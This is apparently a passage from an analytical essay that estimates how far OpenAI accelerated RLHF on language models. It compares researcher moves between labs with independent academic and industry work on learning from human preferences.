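Irving's career allows a small comparison of OpenAI and DeepMind. His team at OpenAI published its first RLHF results on language models a little over two years after he joined, and GopherCite appeared a little over two years after he joined DeepMind. He should have been faster at DeepMind, since he already knew the method and could read OpenAI's papers, so DeepMind may have been a slower place for this work. But GopherCite was a more ambitious system, DeepMind had to build Gopher first, and Irving worked on other projects in between.

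Nobody can choose between these explanations with only one mover. If researchers' output varies by about 30% from one job to the next for reasons unrelated to the employer, a single mover will typically make two identical labs look about 30% apart. With 100 independent movers, the error falls to about 3%. Economists call this problem limited mobility bias, and it makes workplaces look more different than they are. For an unbiased estimate of a firm effect:

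average of (estimated effect)² = (true effect)² + variance of the noise

Economists can subtract the noise only if they can measure it. Kline describes data from two periods in which 43% of the firms were each linked to the rest by only one mover. For such a firm, an economist can't tell how much of the mover's change in pay is noise, because there is nobody to compare the mover with. Irving was the only prominent preference-learning researcher to go from OpenAI to DeepMind before Sparrow, and Leike was the only one to go the other way.

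Neither of them moved at random. The method still works if talented people gather at good workplaces, but not if people choose a workplace because it suits them in particular. Leike later left OpenAI because he thought it was neglecting safety, and joined Anthropic, where he expected to do better work. If he did, that shows that Anthropic suited him, but not that it would have suited a typical OpenAI researcher. Economists sometimes avoid this problem by studying people who lost their jobs when a plant closed, since they did not choose to leave, but none of the moves that matter here happened for a reason like that.

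The model also assumes that people take the same abilities to every job, apart from gradual changes such as gaining experience. Irving arrived at OpenAI with little knowledge of AI safety and left as one of the field's leading researchers. His work at DeepMind came after OpenAI had trained him, so it can't show what he would have done if he had gone there straight from Google Brain in 2017.

Even data on thousands of movers could only show how researchers' output changes when they leave OpenAI for DeepMind as it was. Without OpenAI, DeepMind might also have had Schulman, and perhaps Amodei and Christiano. If star colleagues account for most of a workplace's effect, DeepMind would then have been a better place to do this research than it was when Irving joined.

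## Are any comparisons free of staff movement?

Yes, but none of them shows how long RLHF on large language models would have taken without OpenAI. University groups with no apparent staff in common with OpenAI were training systems on human judgements before OpenAI existed. In September 2019, one such group and OpenAI each trained a summariser on human ratings, so preference learning would probably have spread to language at about the same time without OpenAI. But the universities worked on a much smaller scale, and the other companies that could afford large models chose other methods.

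### Three tests of independence

A research line has to pass three tests to be a clean control:

1. People: nobody who worked on it had come from OpenAI, and OpenAI had not hired anyone who would otherwise have worked on it.
2. Papers: it did not rely on methods that OpenAI staff had published.
3. Date: its result came before OpenAI's comparable result, so OpenAI's success can't have prompted it.

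Any work from before December 2015, when OpenAI began, passes all three. But it shows only how far the field had got by then, so an analyst still has to guess how fast the field would have moved afterwards without OpenAI.

### Preference learning before OpenAI

Learned reward models are much older than OpenAI. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watched an agent and scored its actions. The agent learned to predict the scores and chose whichever action it expected to score best. In Tetris, it averaged more than 50 lines a game by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a person.

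In Paris, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, learned from rankings instead of scores. They were interested in swarms of robots, where a person can see whether the swarm is doing well but can't say what each robot should be rewarded for. Their method, which extended one they had published in 2011, repeats three steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a way of behaving.
2. An expert says whether it is better than the best demonstration so far.
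3. The software updates its model of the expert's preferences and picks a promising new behaviour to demonstrate.

The model of the expert is a weighted sum:

utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + ... 

Each u is the share of time the robot spends in one kind of situation, and each w is a weight learned from the rankings. If a robot spends 70% of its time moving freely (weight 2) and 30% bumping into walls (weight −1), its utility is 1.1.

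Akrour and colleagues tested this method on two small simulated problems: getting a car up a hill and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient. After about 15 rankings, it did as well as a method that learns from an expert's demonstration. In both tests, a formula was used in place of the expert, and the networks that controlled the car and the doses had only 37 and 397 parameters.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University asked for choices between pairs of short runs that began from the same state. Their method learned effectively on four benchmark problems. Christiano and colleagues (2017) say that the answers were again simulated, and that their own way of asking for comparisons closely follows this one.

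Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm takes the same basic approach as the Paris group's, but they applied it at a larger scale. The Paris group's continuous tasks had four degrees of freedom, while the simulated robots of 2017 had dozens, and a weighted sum could no longer describe what people wanted. The 2017 team also asked people about short clips rather than whole demonstrations, which let them collect about 100 times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human effort.

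The five years from 2012 to 2017 don't measure how long the field would have been delayed without OpenAI. The algorithms that trained the agents in the 2017 paper date from 2015 and 2016, so nobody could have done the same work in 2012. Once those algorithms existed, the joint team needed only a year or two. Other groups were publishing on learning from ratings or rankings almost every year, and one of them could plausibly have combined that approach with the new algorithms soon afterwards. This is a guess, though, because none of the work from before OpenAI had handled tasks nearly as hard as Atari games or a backflip.

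### Translation, dialogue and summaries

Three university projects applied human feedback to language in 2018 and 2019, while OpenAI was moving from games to text. None of their authors appears on OpenAI's preference learning papers from 2017 to 2022, and all of them listed universities as their employers. Some may have worked at one of the labs later, but that can't have affected these papers.

For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler at Heidelberg collected judgements of 800 machine translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen people rated translations from 1 to 5, and 14 people compared them in pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, then used each to improve a translation system by reinforcement learning.

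They measured the results with BLEU, which scores a translation out of 100 by its overlap with a human one. The ratings raised the score from 27.0 to 28.1, and the comparisons raised it to 27.8. Training on human translations would have added up to seven points, but those are far more expensive than ratings. The gains were modest, and nobody asked people whether they preferred the improved translations. The reward models also trained on 90,000 translations scored by software, because 800 were too few.

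In an earlier project, some of the same researchers had learned nothing useful from 148,000 star ratings by users of a shopping site. Kreutzer and colleagues blamed unreliable ratings, and devoted much of their paper to how consistently people judge translations. OpenAI reported a similar problem with its own judges 16 months later. So some people outside OpenAI learned that the quality of judgements matters before OpenAI did.

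At MIT, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) put more than 40 chatbots online and collected about 14,000 exchanges for *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They then rewarded new chatbots for signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as positive language, longer conversations and the number of times a user typed "ha".

The chatbots trained without a penalty for drift learned to ask a question every turn and make every reply as long as possible. Those trained with the penalty became polite and cheerful, and users responded more positively to them than to the original model but did not rate their quality any higher.

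Jaques and colleagues also tried training a chatbot on users' explicit votes for and against individual replies. This chatbot scored lower than one trained on the sentiment of users' messages, though with wide margins of error. Users had rarely voted, and the researchers concluded that explicit feedback does not scale. They cited the 2017 joint paper as an example of the approach to avoid. Their conclusion was reasonable given their data, but it was a reason not to pursue RLHF. OpenAI dealt with the shortage of votes by paying people to give tens of thousands of judgements.

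The closest match to OpenAI's work came from researchers at Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues started from a weakness in ROUGE, the usual automatic score for summaries, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. More than half of the summaries that ROUGE scored as good were not good according to human ratings.

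They replaced ROUGE with a reward model:

1. They took 2,500 ratings of summaries of 500 news articles, which other researchers had already collected.
2. They turned the ratings into pairs and trained a reward model to predict the better summary in each pair, using the same formula as RLHF.
3. They used the reward model to train two summarisers by reinforcement learning.

One summariser selected sentences from the article. Five readers compared it with two strong existing systems on 30 articles and gave it an average of 2.52 out of 3, against 2.27 and 1.66 for the other two. The other summariser also rephrased the sentences it selected. On 20 articles, readers preferred it in 75% of cases to the same system trained on ROUGE, and preferred the ROUGE version in 15%.

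These are small tests, but the result is surprisingly close to what OpenAI had that month. Ziegler and colleagues called the Darmstadt work "concurrent work" and said they aimed to explore human feedback more generally and with more computing. Their summariser trained on 60,000 human choices, 24 times as many as Darmstadt's, and mostly learned to copy whole sentences. In effect, both groups had used human judgements to train a program that picks sentences from a news article. Only OpenAI's model could also continue stories in a chosen style.

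The people test should also count researchers whom OpenAI hired from academia. Ryan Lowe, who later co-led the InstructGPT team, had co-written a paper on reinforcement learning for translation that Kreutzer and colleagues cite. That paper used simulated rewards, and Lowe did not belong to the Heidelberg or Darmstadt groups, so his move probably did little to slow this line of research. But it shows that OpenAI's hiring could slow university research as well as DeepMind's.

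### Influence through papers

A group with no staff from OpenAI could still have learned from OpenAI's published methods. Citations are only a rough guide to how much a group learned. For example, Kreutzer and colleagues credit the 2017 joint paper for the formula in their pairwise reward model. But the formula dates from 1952, and the pairwise model did worse than the one trained on ratings, so they would have lost very little without the 2017 paper.

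Böhm and colleagues do not cite the 2017 paper. They build on earlier work from Darmstadt, *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018), which shares its name with the Paris group's method but is a different method. The Darmstadt method learns a ranking of possible summaries from a user's choices, then trains a summariser on that ranking by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues mention the 2017 paper only as an example of preference learning applied to Atari.

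A better check is to ask what Böhm and colleagues would have lacked if OpenAI had never existed. None of their main components came from OpenAI. Their ratings came from other academics, and their reward model used BERT, a language network from Google. Some of the Darmstadt researchers had helped to develop one of the two summarisers, and researchers outside the group had developed the other. This check can't detect encouragement, though. OpenAI and DeepMind had shown in 2017 that learning from human preferences worked on hard problems, which may have made the topic more attractive to everyone.

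OpenAI also took ideas from the universities, and those ideas would have existed without it. Ziegler and colleagues took their penalty for drift from a paper by Jaques and colleagues and an earlier one by some of the same researchers. The penalty later became a standard part of RLHF at all three labs. Ouyang and colleagues list the work on translation and dialogue among the influences on RLHF for language models.

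### What Google and Meta did instead

Universities could not afford models with billions of parameters, so the natural controls for RLHF at that scale are other large companies, such as Google and Meta. OpenAI's best-known specialists in preference learning had left for DeepMind, Anthropic or a nonprofit, not for the teams that built the systems below.

Google's FLAN (2021) trained a language model on a wide range of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions, without anyone having to judge the model's answers. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on FLAN's data and compared it with a GPT-3 that had learned from contractors' example answers. People preferred the FLAN version to this baseline 29.8% of the time, and preferred InstructGPT to it 73.4% of the time. The test used requests from OpenAI's customers, which suited InstructGPT because it had trained on similar ones. Nearly half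 of the requests asked the model to write something, and only 3.5% asked it to classify something.

The chatbots LaMDA, from Google, and BlenderBot 3, from Meta, came closer to RLHF because their developers did collect human judgements. Glaese and colleagues report that LaMDA's judges labelled finished conversations against separate criteria for quality and safety, while BlenderBot 3's users marked each reply as good or bad and could suggest a better one. Both teams therefore used absolute ratings rather than choices between replies, and neither used reinforcement learning.

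Google and Meta may not have used RLHF for LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 because RLHF on large models depended on one group of people. InstructGPT, GopherCite, Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant all involved researchers who had worked at OpenAI, while the LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 teams had none. The other possible explanation is that Google and Meta did not need RLHF yet. Their chatbots had no paying customers, and simpler methods gave some of the same benefits. OpenAI itself relied on imitation for a time.

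The second explanation seems more likely for Google and Meta. By 2020 anyone could read how to train a language model on human preferences, and university groups with tiny budgets had made similar methods work. The Darmstadt group, for example, ran its 2018 experiments on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Google was able to build LaMDA, so it could surely have managed RLHF if it had thought the results worth the effort. The circle's rare contribution was probably its conviction that RLHF would be worth the effort, more than its skill in doing it.

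Either way, RLHF would have arrived later at these companies, but the explanations differ on how much OpenAI contributed. If adoption depended entirely on the circle of researchers, another employer could have hired the same people, and OpenAI's own contribution might be small. If Google and Meta had no reason of their own to adopt RLHF, OpenAI may have contributed more, because it gave them one by selling a language model to customers who wanted it to follow instructions, and later by releasing ChatGPT. A different employer of the same researchers might not have done either.

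Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3 clearly fail the tests of papers and date, since their developers could read everything OpenAI had published. But that access makes it more informative that neither chatbot used RLHF three years after OpenAI's first results with it on language models. Neither company would have been likely to adopt RLHF sooner without OpenAI's papers. But Google might have if it had employed OpenAI's researchers, so three years is not a minimum for OpenAI's contribution.

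### Results from before each move

Another way to avoid the effects of a move is to compare only what the labs had achieved before it. By the time Irving joined DeepMind, around the end of 2019, OpenAI had trained language models on human preferences, while DeepMind's published experiments on preference learning involved games and other simulated tasks. So OpenAI was already ahead in applying preference learning to language before Irving's move could have reduced its lead.

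This comparison can't show how long the lead would have lasted. Irving moved only about three months after OpenAI's paper, so the comparison shows only that DeepMind was at least three months behind. Without Irving, the gap could have been four months or four years. The two labs had also been writing papers together since 2017, and ending the comparison in 2019 does not correct for that collaboration.

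This approach is more useful for Leike's move, since Stiennon and colleagues had already made RLHF work on summaries before he arrived. Even with the same cut-off, Anthropic can't serve as a control for the early years, because it had no results of its own before 2021.

### The best available comparison

| Research line | People | Papers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and Stone, Akrour and colleagues, Wilson and colleagues | No link | No link | Before OpenAI existed |
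| Kreutzer and colleagues | No shared authors | Took one formula from the 2017 joint paper | 16 months before OpenAI's first results on language |
| Jaques and colleagues | No shared authors | Cited the 2017 joint paper but rejected its approach | Two months before |
| Böhm and colleagues | No shared authors | Very little influence | Same month |
| LaMDA, FLAN, BlenderBot 3 | No known move from OpenAI's early team | Could use all of OpenAI's papers | One to three years after |

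The best comparison is with Böhm and colleagues, who, like OpenAI, learned a reward model from human judgements and used it for reinforcement learning on text. Their work almost passes all three tests and appeared slightly earlier in September 2019 than OpenAI's. In the formula for OpenAI's contribution, G is roughly zero, and s and d are probably both small, so OpenAI seems to have brought forward the first use of this method on summaries by very little, if at all.

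That conclusion applies only to a small demonstration. The Darmstadt group used reinforcement learning to train only the part of its system that selects sentences, and left BERT fixed because it had too little data and computing power to train it further. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained whole language models on about 26 times as many human judgements. The Darmstadt group also hoped to try its method on translation and dialogue, but it would have needed a much richer partner to work at that scale. Google was the obvious candidate, but it chose a different method for LaMDA.
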